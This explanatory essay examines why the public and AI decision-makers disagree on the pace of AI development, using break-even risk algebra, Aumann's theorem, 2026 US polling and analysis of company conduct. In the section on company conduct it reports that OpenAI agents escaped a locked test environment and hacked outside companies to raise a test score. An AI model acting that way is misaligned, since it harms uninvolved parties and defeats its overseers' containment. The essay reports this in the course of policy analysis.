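# The gap between the public and decision-makers over how much risk to take on the pace of AI development

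## Disagreeing about the risk and disagreeing about what risk is worth taking

The pace of AI development is the speed at which companies build and release more capable AI systems. It has become a political question because many people, including some who build these systems, think AI could kill a large share of humanity or permanently take control from people. Slower development would leave more time to find and fix dangers, but it would also delay any benefits, such as new medicines and faster economic growth. Only a few companies build the most capable systems, so a small group of decision-makers sets the pace: the heads of those companies, their main investors and senior government leaders.

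Most people polled want AI development to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September 2026 survey of American adults in which 64% thought the pace too fast and 8% too slow. Companies have kept building. Yet *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) noted that even heads of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted one for fear that China would gain an advantage.

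The public and decision-makers may disagree about how dangerous AI development is, or about how much danger is worth accepting. If they disagree about the danger, at least one side is wrong, and better information would narrow the gap. But two people can agree exactly on how dangerous something is and still make opposite choices about it, in which case more information may not help.

### Risk estimates and risk tolerance

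A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to a bad outcome. Risk tolerance is the highest probability of that outcome the person will accept for a given benefit. A mountaineer and her neighbour may both put the chance of dying on a certain peak at one in a hundred, but only the mountaineer is willing to accept that risk to climb it.

When people estimate a risk differently, they disagree about facts, and evidence could in principle settle the disagreement. Differences in how much risk people will accept often come from disagreement over how good or bad the outcomes would be, which can remain even when everyone agrees on all the facts.

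Neither polls nor conduct clearly show whether people disagree about the risk or about what risk is worth taking. Polls record stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Respondents give up nothing by saying that AI is moving too fast, and the question rarely mentions what people would have to give up for slower development. Conduct is evidence of revealed preferences, which observers infer from what people do. If a company head calls for a slowdown and then trains a larger model, the stated preference conflicts with the apparent revealed one. The call may still be sincere, since the same person might stop if every competitor did.

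### The break-even risk

A little algebra shows how estimates and tolerance combine. Suppose a leader must either go ahead with a powerful AI system or hold back, and count holding back as zero. Going ahead brings a gain G if all goes well and a loss L if it ends in catastrophe. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of going ahead is

(1 − p)G − pL.

The leader should go ahead when this is above zero and hold back when it is below. At zero the two choices are equally good, which happens when G = p(G + L). The break-even risk is therefore

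p\* = G / (G + L).

Dividing top and bottom by G gives 1 / (1 + L/G), so only the ratio of the loss to the gain matters.

| Loss as a multiple of the gain | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

Doctors have long used the same reasoning. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts that Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought it into medicine in 1975, for cases where a doctor must decide whether to treat without being sure that the patient is ill. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If holding back replaces treatment and catastrophe replaces the disease, B becomes L, H becomes G, and the two formulas are identical.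 In *The threshold model revisited*, the decision-maker may be the physician or the patient. A patient at least chooses a risk to their own body, whereas the heads of AI companies choose for everybody.

Suppose two leaders both put the probability of catastrophe at 10%. The first counts the loss as 20 times the gain, which makes the break-even risk about 4.8%. Going ahead is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 20, or −1.1 times the gain, so this leader stops. The second counts the loss as 4 times the gain, which makes the break-even risk 20%. Going ahead is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 4, or +0.5 times the gain, so this leader proceeds. They have read the same reports and believe the same forecasts, but they disagree about how bad the loss would be relative to the gain.

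Facts still matter a great deal in this example. If both leaders believed the risk was 50%, both would stop, and at 1% both would proceed. Their different values lead to different decisions only when their shared estimate is between 4.8% and 20%. How much of the real dispute over AI is about values therefore depends partly on whether honest estimates fall between people's break-even risks.

Under the formula, a leader's free choice to go ahead shows at most that the leader estimates the risk to be below their own break-even risk. A leader who estimates the risk at 1% and has a break-even risk of 5% would go ahead, and so would a leader who estimates it at 15% and has a break-even risk of 20%.

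### The hope that shared facts would be enough

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose scenarios have influenced how leaders in the field picture advanced AI, has argued that AI could help rivals agree on the facts. He made the argument in *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), an interview on the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

Developers would train an AI system for predictive accuracy and test it on events outside its training data. They would then use interpretability techniques to examine the system's internal representations and find out what it treats as true. Political opponents or rival countries could each do this for themselves. Shulman expects that "their AIs will all give the same answer", much as scientists of every religion agree about plate tectonics. A politician who didn't understand the engineering could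 still see that systems built by people with opposed interests had reached the same conclusion. It would also be easy to catch anyone who misreported that conclusion.

In Shulman's extended example, COVID-19, trusted advisers could have shown senior Chinese officials early on how an uncontrolled outbreak would harm the country and the party, and shown an American president which delays could keep a vaccine from arriving before the next election. This is persuasive as far as it goes, but these leaders already had strong reasons of their own to want the outbreak contained or the vaccine delivered. They lacked knowledge of how to achieve those goals, whereas the two leaders in the example above lack no such knowledge.

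Shulman had applied the idea to the pace of AI a year earlier, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Shulman said that if slowing down could avert a 10% risk of disaster, it would be "a clear win" to spend one to three years on the most dangerous stretch of development instead of a few months. Strong evidence of the danger would make each government want to slow down more and give it better grounds to believe that its rival wanted the same.

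The answer can be "clear" even though people weigh the outcomes so differently, because Shulman has in mind a less stark choice than going ahead or holding back for ever. Suppose that a delay does an amount of harm c and lowers the probability of catastrophe by d. Going slower is then better whenever d(G + L) is greater than c. If d is ten percentage points, even the bolder leader, for whom L is 4G, should accept any delay that does less harm than losing half of the entire gain. A delay of two years would hardly do that much harm. So a modest slowdown can appeal to people with very different values, provided that they agree it would reduce the risk.

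That is a strong reply to the two-leader example, but its weak point is c. Two years may matter little to a country but a great deal to an eighty-year-old leader who hopes that AI will produce a treatment for ageing in time.

Shulman also warned that once safety work has brought the risk down to 1% or 0.1%, people "round that to zero" and go ahead, and that a party that habitually acts whenever the risk drops below some percentage makes cooperation harder. That percentage is in effect a break-even risk, and governments can disagree about it even when they agree on everything the evidence shows.

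### What Aumann's theorem covers

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) shows when disagreement over facts should disappear. Two people start with the same priors, meaning the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence. Each then receives some private information and forms a posterior, an updated probability, for an event. Aumann proved that if these posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because it requires that both people know the posteriors, that each knows the other knows them, and so on without end.

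Aumann illustrated his theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each sees one toss. The one who sees heads gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and the one who sees tails gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each sees several tosses and neither knows how many the other saw, one exchange may not be enough. They must then keep announcing revised probabilities, and the theorem implies that the numbers will eventually match.

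The proof starts with the set of situations that the two people commonly know to be possible. The first person's information splits this set into cells, and that person assigns the event the same probability in every cell, so the event has that probability over the whole set too. The same reasoning applies to the second person, whose information splits the set differently. Since the two share a prior, the event has only one probability over the whole set, so their probabilities must be equal.

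The theorem leaves two gaps in the case for Shulman's hope. First, it assumes that people start with the same priors. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities. They may suspect each other of bias, or they may simply have different priors, and exchanging information does not remove an "innate" difference of that sort. Second, Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identified four further assumptions that the proof uses but the theorem does not state, including common knowledge that both people update in the standard way. Priors should matter more than usual for AI catastrophe, because there is no series of past cases to learn from. Some factual disagreement could therefore survive a long and honest exchange.

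The theorem's larger limitation is that it covers only probabilities, not G or L. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* makes the general point that a decision requires a cost function as well as probabilities, and that the user has to supply that function. Two leaders could therefore meet all of Aumann's conditions, agree on a probability of 10%, and still disagree about what to do next.

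### Facts inside values

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman pointed out that apparent disputes about values often contain factual claims, so AI advisers could help settle more than narrow technical questions. Defenders of the divine right of kings relied on the claim that a god had granted a mandate. Opponents of letting women into the professions argued that women did not want to enter them, but Shulman remarked that this would have made the bar pointless. Reformers who exposed such claims weakened positions that had seemed to rest purely on principle.

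The same is probably true of the ratio L/G. A leader who counts the loss as only 4 times the gain may be assuming that AI will cure most diseases within ten years, or that a slower programme would never deliver the same cures. These predictions may be false, and correcting them might raise the ratio to 12 without changing what the leader cares about. When two people weigh the same outcome differently, an observer should therefore ask what each thinks the outcome would include.

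Some of the difference could still remain. How much weight to give the lives of future generations against those of people now alive, or one's own survival against other people's, is a value judgment. Shulman's best guess was that AI would bring "convergence on empirical truth wherever it exists", which covers only empirical questions and so leaves these open.

Timing is also a practical difficulty, because decisions about pace come early, before the technology is mature enough for every party to train its own adviser. At that stage, by Shulman's account, a country or company that is behind has little ability to check the leader's system for hidden loyalties. The leader may also refuse to hand the system over, because it is the source of the leader's bargaining power. A weaker AI might still get some of the truth out of a stronger one by cross-examining it.

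### Four explanations for the gap

One possible explanation for the gap is that decision-makers and the public hold different beliefs. Decision-makers may think catastrophe is less likely than the public does, or that the benefits are larger. They may also accept that the danger is serious but doubt that slowing down would help. Shulman noted that the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public statement on the risk of extinction but not the open letter asking for a six-month pause. Shulman also agreed with the statement but not the letter, mainly on the judgement that a pause would do more good later, when AI is stronger and progress is faster. Someone who knew only that a person hadn't signed the letter could easily mistake that for indifference to the risk.

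People with different values would accept different ratios of loss to gain even if they expected the same consequences. If differences in values drive the gap, it should persist between members of the public and decision-makers who give the same risk estimate and foresee the same benefits.

Competition changes the value of holding back. The cautious leader, for whom the loss is 20 times the gain, may face a rival who will build the same system at the same 10% risk if the leader does not. If the leader would share in a catastrophe but in none of the gain, holding back is worth −2 times the gain instead of zero. Going ahead is still worth −1.1 times the gain, so it is now the better of two bad choices. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman observed that the wish for safety can itself intensify the race, since people will argue that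 it would be frightening to let another country go fastest.

People disagree about whether real decision-makers are in that position. In a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of such a trap, each side does better by building AI regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that neither built it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* denies that AI fits this model. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the AI company Anthropic, says in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that too many of those involved actually want to race. If he is right, a treaty that removed the fear of rivals would slow some of them much less than their public statements suggest.

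Personal stakes are gains or losses that fall on the decision-maker rather than the public, such as a fortune or a place in history. Their effect on a leader's choices can look the same as a difference in values. Suppose that, if all goes well, the cautious leader also stands to gain privately four times what the leader counts as the public gain. G is now five times as large, so the ratio of loss to gain falls from 20 to 4 and the break-even risk rises from 4.8% to 20%. This leader now behaves exactly like the bolder one, while still agreeing with the public about how bad a catastrophe would be for everyone else. Selling a shareholding would help separate personal stakes from values, because the sale would change a leader's choice only if the money had influenced it. A place in history can't be sold, so its influence is much harder to isolate.

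## What opinion polls show about the pace the public wants

Repeated polls of Americans about the pace of AI have produced stable results. Roughly six or seven adults in ten say AI is moving too fast, and about eight in ten choose care when the only options are speed and care. Their reasons, and what they would give up for a slower pace, are harder to determine.

### Is AI moving too fast?

Between 24 and 28 September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development in the United States. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% said it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Labow reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answered too fast.

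Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, got almost the same result when it surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% said too slowly. Pew asked "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." and let people answer "not sure", which 16% did.

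Two other pollsters found similar results. In YouGov's polling with *The Economist*, 71% said the pace was too fast on 9–11 May 2026, and 65% said so three weeks later. YouGov describes the two questions only as similar, so the drop may reflect wording or chance rather than a change in opinion. Fox News (2026) interviewed 1,005 registered voters from 23 to 26 January and asked about the use of AI in the country rather than its development. About six in ten thought AI use was moving too quickly.

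| Poll | Dates (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The share answering "too quickly" hardly varies between the polls, while the shares answering "about right" and "too slowly" vary a good deal. Part of the reason is probably Pew's "not sure" option, which seems to have drawn people away from "about right" and "too slowly" but not from "too quickly". People with no firm view may choose the middle answer when they have to pick one. If so, the 27% who answered "about right" in the AP-NORC poll overstates how many Americans are content with the pace. Among Pew respondents who gave an opinion, three-quarters said "too quickly".

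Biased sampling is a less likely explanation for the result. Pew's cumulative response rate, which counts everyone who declined at any stage of recruitment, was only 3% (Pew Research Center, 2026). People who agree to join a survey panel could differ from those who don't in ways that weighting fails to correct. But Fox News drew its sample from a voter file and did most of its interviews by telephone, YouGov used its own online panel, and both got results similar to Pew's.

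The differences between groups are less dependable. Democrats and Republicans were five points apart in YouGov's survey at the end of May (71% and 66%) and 22 points apart in AP-NORC's in September. The issue may have become more partisan over the summer, as President Trump came out against a slowdown, but the pollsters and the wording also differed. Another survey by either pollster would be better evidence than this comparison.

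Polls disagree about how opinion varies with age. Pew found that between 61% and 65% of every age group said AI was developing too quickly. AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried about the pace than people 60 and over, while Fox News in January found voters under 30 less worried than voters 65 and over. Pew's margin of error for adults under 30 was 4.3 percentage points, and smaller polls have wider ones, so these patterns are weak evidence for any theory about age. The results by sex are more consistent. Women were more likely than men to say AI was developing too fast in both the Pew survey (68% against 58%) and the Fox News one.

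Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, measured how the pace of AI development compared with people's expectations, not the pace they wanted. It found that 51% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. Someone surprised by fast progress may still welcome it, so the 51% does not conflict with the higher figures elsewhere.

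None of these questions has been asked for long enough to show a trend, but a broader one has. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share saying so was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It was again 52% in June 2026, although AI systems had become much more capable in those three years.

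### Choosing between speed and care

Some pollsters ask people to choose between slower and faster AI development, and state a drawback of each. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported a Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to take their time over AI and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if that led to mistakes. Majorities of every generation chose the slower option, from 63% of millennials to 91% of baby boomers.

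In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a Gallup poll that asked people to choose between rules and speed. 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% preferred to maintain the rules, as did 79% of Republicans.

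In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI development, to manage potential risks to the country, and rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries such as China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose rapid advancement (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

The same polling firms ran that poll and Fox's January one, six weeks apart and with nearly the same method, so comparing the two gives a rough test of how wording affects the results. About 80% chose care in December, but only about 60% said "too fast" in January. Opinion is unlikely to have shifted by 20 points in that time. More probably, up to a fifth of voters think that AI is moving at an acceptable speed and also that developers should be careful. They choose care over haste when asked to pick between them, and headline writers then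 count them among those who want AI to slow down. The change from "development" to "use" in the question may also explain some of the difference.

So the forced-choice results do not show how many people want AI to go slower than it does now. The favoured option also tends to be attractive in itself, since hardly anyone is against getting things right the first time. Gallup's version joins AI safety to data security, so someone whose only worry is that companies will leak their medical records would choose the rules. In Pew's February survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

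Still, the forced-choice questions included a drawback to slowing down, which the "too fast" questions did not. Most respondents chose the slower course even though it meant delayed breakthroughs in the Harris poll and slower development in Gallup's. These drawbacks were vague and respondents did not have to bear them, but the answers are evidence against the idea that support for a slower pace vanishes as soon as somebody mentions a drawback.

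Sponsors with a cause may choose questions that favour it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. That phrase combines two policies, so a person who wanted strict rules but no delay would have had trouble answering. The 80% figure came from a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, founded to strengthen American competitiveness in technology. The two sponsors have opposed aims but got similar results, as did news organisations and Pew, so the sponsors' influence is probably small.

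CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about what AI could do for science. In terms of the break-even formula, they think the gain is real and want a better chance of getting it safely.

### Questions that mention China

In Fox's December poll, only two in ten respondents chose speed, even though the question gave competition with China as the reason for going fast. The usual argument against slowing down is that China would take the lead. If Americans found that argument persuasive, their support for caution should fall when a pollster mentions it.

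Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling firm Change Research conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even when the pollsters presented it as possibly giving up the American lead to China.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* suggests the opposite. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, concluded that Americans care strongly about keeping a competitive edge over China. It said the public appears to agree with the Trump administration that winning the AI race should be a top national priority. Gallup's poll gives this view some support, since 79% of respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

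These results are compatible because a person can want both the lead and safety rules, and will say yes to each when asked separately. Only a question that makes people choose between the two shows which matters more, and in Gallup's survey most of the people who wanted to be ahead chose to keep the rules. The AP-NORC poll gives another indication of priorities. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China.

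How strongly the public appears to want the United States to lead in AI also depends on how pollsters measure it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43% of respondents called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. That is far below Gallup's 79%, probably in large part because Gallup's figure seems to include people for whom leadership is only somewhat important. A politician can therefore accurately cite Gallup's figure to show public support for the race, while an opponent can accurately cite Pew's.

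Poll questions about losing the lead in AI are harder to interpret because many respondents don't think the United States is ahead. When the same Pew survey asked which country was more advanced in AI, 36% named China and 12% the United States, while 18% thought they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. Those who named China think the United States has already lost the lead, so they wouldn't expect strict rules to give it away. Some of them may have chosen regulation in the Change Research poll partly for that reason, and might answer differently if they believed the United States was ahead.

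Others reject the argument itself. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who took part in the AP-NORC poll, told the Associated Press that she couldn't see why competition should rule out a more humane approach. She described the reasoning she objected to as "they're doing it, so we have to do it". Under the formula in the previous section, holding back is less valuable if a rival will go ahead anyway. Stewart may doubt that the rival would go ahead regardless, which is a disagreement with the government about facts, or she may think some things are wrong to do even if somebody else will do them, which is a disagreement about values. A poll would record the same answer in either case.

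### Outside the United States

Whether a similar gap exists elsewhere is much less certain, because international surveys more often cover AI's benefits, or who is winning, than its speed. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) describes a survey in several countries by the British firm Public First, in which respondents in much of the world saw China as the leading power in AI. This result doesn't show whether they want China, or anyone else, to slow down.

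Attitudes to AI differ between countries. In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. If people who see more benefit in AI also accept faster development, most Chinese respondents may be comfortable with a government that develops AI quickly, and the gap between the public and decision-makers could be small or absent there.

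Enthusiasm for AI products in China is weak evidence that people there don't want development to slow. Many Americans like the products they use and still want a slowdown, and the same could be true in China. The Ipsos sample there was also more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole, and people may hesitate to criticise a technology their government has made a national priority. Still, the Ipsos figures show that American polls cannot be treated as the opinion of the public everywhere.

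Few of the leading AI companies are European, so a Dutch voter who wants AI to slow down disagrees mainly with company heads and political leaders in other countries. Even if the Dutch government did exactly what its voters wanted, it could do little about the pace of development.

### What people know, and how much they use AI

Critics of these polls sometimes argue that the public knows too little about AI for its views on pace to mean much. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults had heard a lot about AI and 48% had heard a little. Asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and fewer than one in 200 named AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Many people who say AI is advancing too quickly are therefore thinking of something different from what worries researchers.

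The public may also have a lower opinion of AI's abilities. In the YouGov survey from the end of May, 43% said AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% said it was about the same and 17% said it was better. If people in the first group want a slowdown, it is probably not mainly because they think AI is about to outthink everyone, though they might expect it to do so later.

If ignorance were causing the unease, people who knew more about AI should be calmer. Quinnipiac asked respondents how much they thought they knew about AI and then how they felt about it.

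| Self-rated knowledge | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Very or somewhat excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 79% | 44% |
| A good amount | 39% | 83% | 44% |
| Just some | 35% | 83% | 37% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 70% | 12% |

The share of people who are very concerned about AI rises steadily with how much they say they know about it. Excitement generally rises too, and people who say they know a great deal are nearly four times as likely to be excited as people who say they know hardly anything. This pattern seems to fit a public that sees both large gains and large dangers better than one that fears the unfamiliar. However, only about 200 people claimed to know a great deal, and nobody tested whether they did. Someone who reads alarming articles about AI every day may become both more worried and more confident that they are well informed.

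Heavy use of AI could be taken as evidence against a public wish to slow it down, since people who truly wanted that would stop paying for AI, or at least stop using it. About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which used a wider measure, found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. The apparent contradiction also shows up in an Ipsos poll described in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, in which 63% said that AI products made them nervous and 63% expected to use AI tools more.

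Using an AI product is weak evidence of how soon a person wants its successors to arrive. A customer who gives up a chatbot loses a useful tool, perhaps while colleagues keep theirs, and has no noticeable effect on development. Similarly, a driver can want a lower speed limit for the whole town and still drive as fast as the rest of the traffic until the limit changes. People who are happy with today's chatbot also have less reason to hurry towards the next one.

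People who use AI more seem to view it less negatively, but even heavy users lean towards pessimism. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,330 adult citizens in February and March what effect AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. Among people who didn't use AI, 46% expected a negative effect and 11% a positive one, compared with 34% and 23% among heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who like AI may use it more.

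A survey about AI also cannot show how much AI matters to people compared with prices, health care or immigration. Someone can sincerely say that AI is moving too fast but rarely think about it. Voters who do care have no obvious party to reward, since 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well, and those who named one were split almost evenly. This is one reason a large majority in the polls may not put much pressure on a government.

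### Jobs, catastrophe and distrust

Some people want slower development because they fear for jobs, and others because they fear a catastrophe. The two groups disagree with decision-makers about different things. Generous support for workers who lose their jobs might satisfy the first group, but it would not address the second group's fear.

More people expect job losses. Pew found that 71% of adults in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and only 5% expected more. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. But 69% of employed respondents had little or no concern that AI would make their own job obsolete. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) found even greater worry about privacy, with 63% of voters saying that AI hurt it and 13% that it helped.

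Fear of extinction looks much rarer at first sight. YouGov asked people whether they agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The statement came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of that outcome, though the survey did not name him. 22% agreed and 50% disagreed, and YouGov concluded that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat.

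The question does not support so strong a conclusion. The statement is about certainty, so a person who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, or even 40%, should disagree with it. The cautious leader in the previous section, who would stop development at a 10% risk, would have been among the 50% who disagreed. Strikingly, about one adult in five accepted such an absolute claim. Softer wording gets a very different result. CBS News found in September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

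Pew's surveys offer some indirect evidence that public concern about AI is not only about jobs. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of respondents who expected fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%, while the share who were more concerned than excited rose only from 51% to 52%. If worry about work were the main source of concern about AI, the two should have risen together. However, some other worry may have eased at the same time and hidden the effect, and Pew's concern question is not about pace.

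Many people probably don't separate these worries. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Associated Press story on the September poll, said his main concern was job losses, including his own, and then brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everybody. CBS News (2026) found in March that people who wouldn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose its use for military analysis. People who answer "too fast" may often be expressing general unease about AI rather than a judgement about any one danger.

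Distrust of the people in charge is another plausible source. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In addition, 65% of Annenberg's respondents and 74% of Quinnipiac's said the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

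When people with these views say "too fast," they may mean too fast for the existing rules. They might accept the present pace under a regulator they trusted. Company heads who call for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up hold much the same view, so they are closer to the public on this point than they appear.

People also oppose things that would speed up AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Quinnipiac found that 65% would oppose an AI data centre in their community and 24% would support one. Among the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. If enough communities refused data centres, AI development would slow down, and observers might mistake many people's concern about their bills for a low tolerance for existential risk.

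### Why "too fast" does not measure risk tolerance

Suppose three people answer a poll about the pace of AI, each thinking only about the risk of catastrophe. Anna estimates the risk at 1% and counts the loss as 999 times the gain, so the most risk she would accept is 0.1%. Ben estimates it at 30% and counts the loss as 4 times the gain, so he would accept up to 20%. Both say AI is moving too fast because they think the risk is too high, although Ben would accept 200 times as much risk as Anna. Carl weighs the outcomes as Ben does but estimates the risk at 5%, so he says the pace is about right.

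Anna and Ben give the same answer to the poll, and Carl gives a different one. But Ben and Carl have the same values and disagree only about a fact, so good evidence about the risk could bring them to the same answer. Evidence that lowered the risk estimate from 30% to 5% would change Ben's mind but not Anna's. A poll finding that 64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast doesn't show how many of them are like Anna and how many are like Ben.

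The answer depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk and what harm the delay would do, as well as on the size of the risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is quite likely but doubts that a delay would help could reasonably call the pace about right, while someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely could still want a short delay if it would do almost no harm. "Too fast" also doesn't show whether a person wants AI to arrive three months later or thirty years later.

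To measure risk tolerance, a pollster would have to tell respondents the probability of catastrophe, the benefits if all goes well, the length of the delay, and how much the delay would reduce the risk. The pollster could then vary the numbers until people changed their answer. The Harris poll comes closest among the surveys described here, because choosing its slow option meant accepting a delay in breakthroughs. But it did not specify which breakthroughs, or how long people would have to wait for them. A respondent who imagined a better phone and one who imagined a cancer drug could both choose the slow option, but the second would be giving up far more.

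## What AI companies do, and what it reveals

An AI company's conduct is hard to interpret as evidence of how much risk decision-makers will accept, even though building a frontier system commits the company's money, staff and reputation. In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown while their companies kept building. Leaders might behave this way whether or not they want to stop racing.

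### Spending, releases and safety policies

AI data centres are the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on what investors believe about AI, and a record third of American wealth is in those shares.

Spending on this scale shows that investors expect AI to be profitable. It shows much less about risk, because the same chips can serve today's customers, train next year's model or run safety experiments. But it makes slowing down more expensive, because an idle data centre loses money every day. A leader who has just bought one therefore has more reason to keep going, even if their beliefs and values haven't changed.

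New models come out quickly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But release dates are a poor guide to what a company is doing internally, as OpenAI's pause in training shows. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including the AI startup Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said the incident forced the company to pause training. In August *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

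OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Five days later, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the company revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. The slowdown that summer was visible in training but not in releases.

Frontier companies also publish safety policies, which California and New York now require by law, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Some have allowed a company to relax its safeguards if rivals lack comparable ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge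 that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause that applied if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small.

Both a company that hated the risk and one that wanted an excuse to drop its safeguards later would want such a clause. The company that hated the risk would want it because adopting strict safeguards alone could make it lose its position without making anybody much safer.

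### Two firms that race for different reasons

Suppose two firms can each race or slow down. A reluctant firm would most like to race while the other slows down, but it would much rather both slowed down than both raced.

| Reluctant firm | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm slows | 3 | 0 |
| Firm races | 4 | 1 |

An eager firm also ranks racing alone first and slowing down alone last. The only difference is that it would rather both firms race than both slow down.

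| Eager firm | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm slows | 2 | 0 |
| Firm races | 4 | 3 |

If its rival slows, the reluctant firm gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing, so racing is better either way. The same is true for the eager firm, which gets 4 rather than 2 by racing if its rival slows, and 3 rather than 0 if its rival races. Both firms therefore race, and an observer who sees only that can't tell which one is reluctant. Yet a binding joint slowdown would raise the reluctant firm's result from 1 to 3 and lower the eager firm's from 3 to 2.

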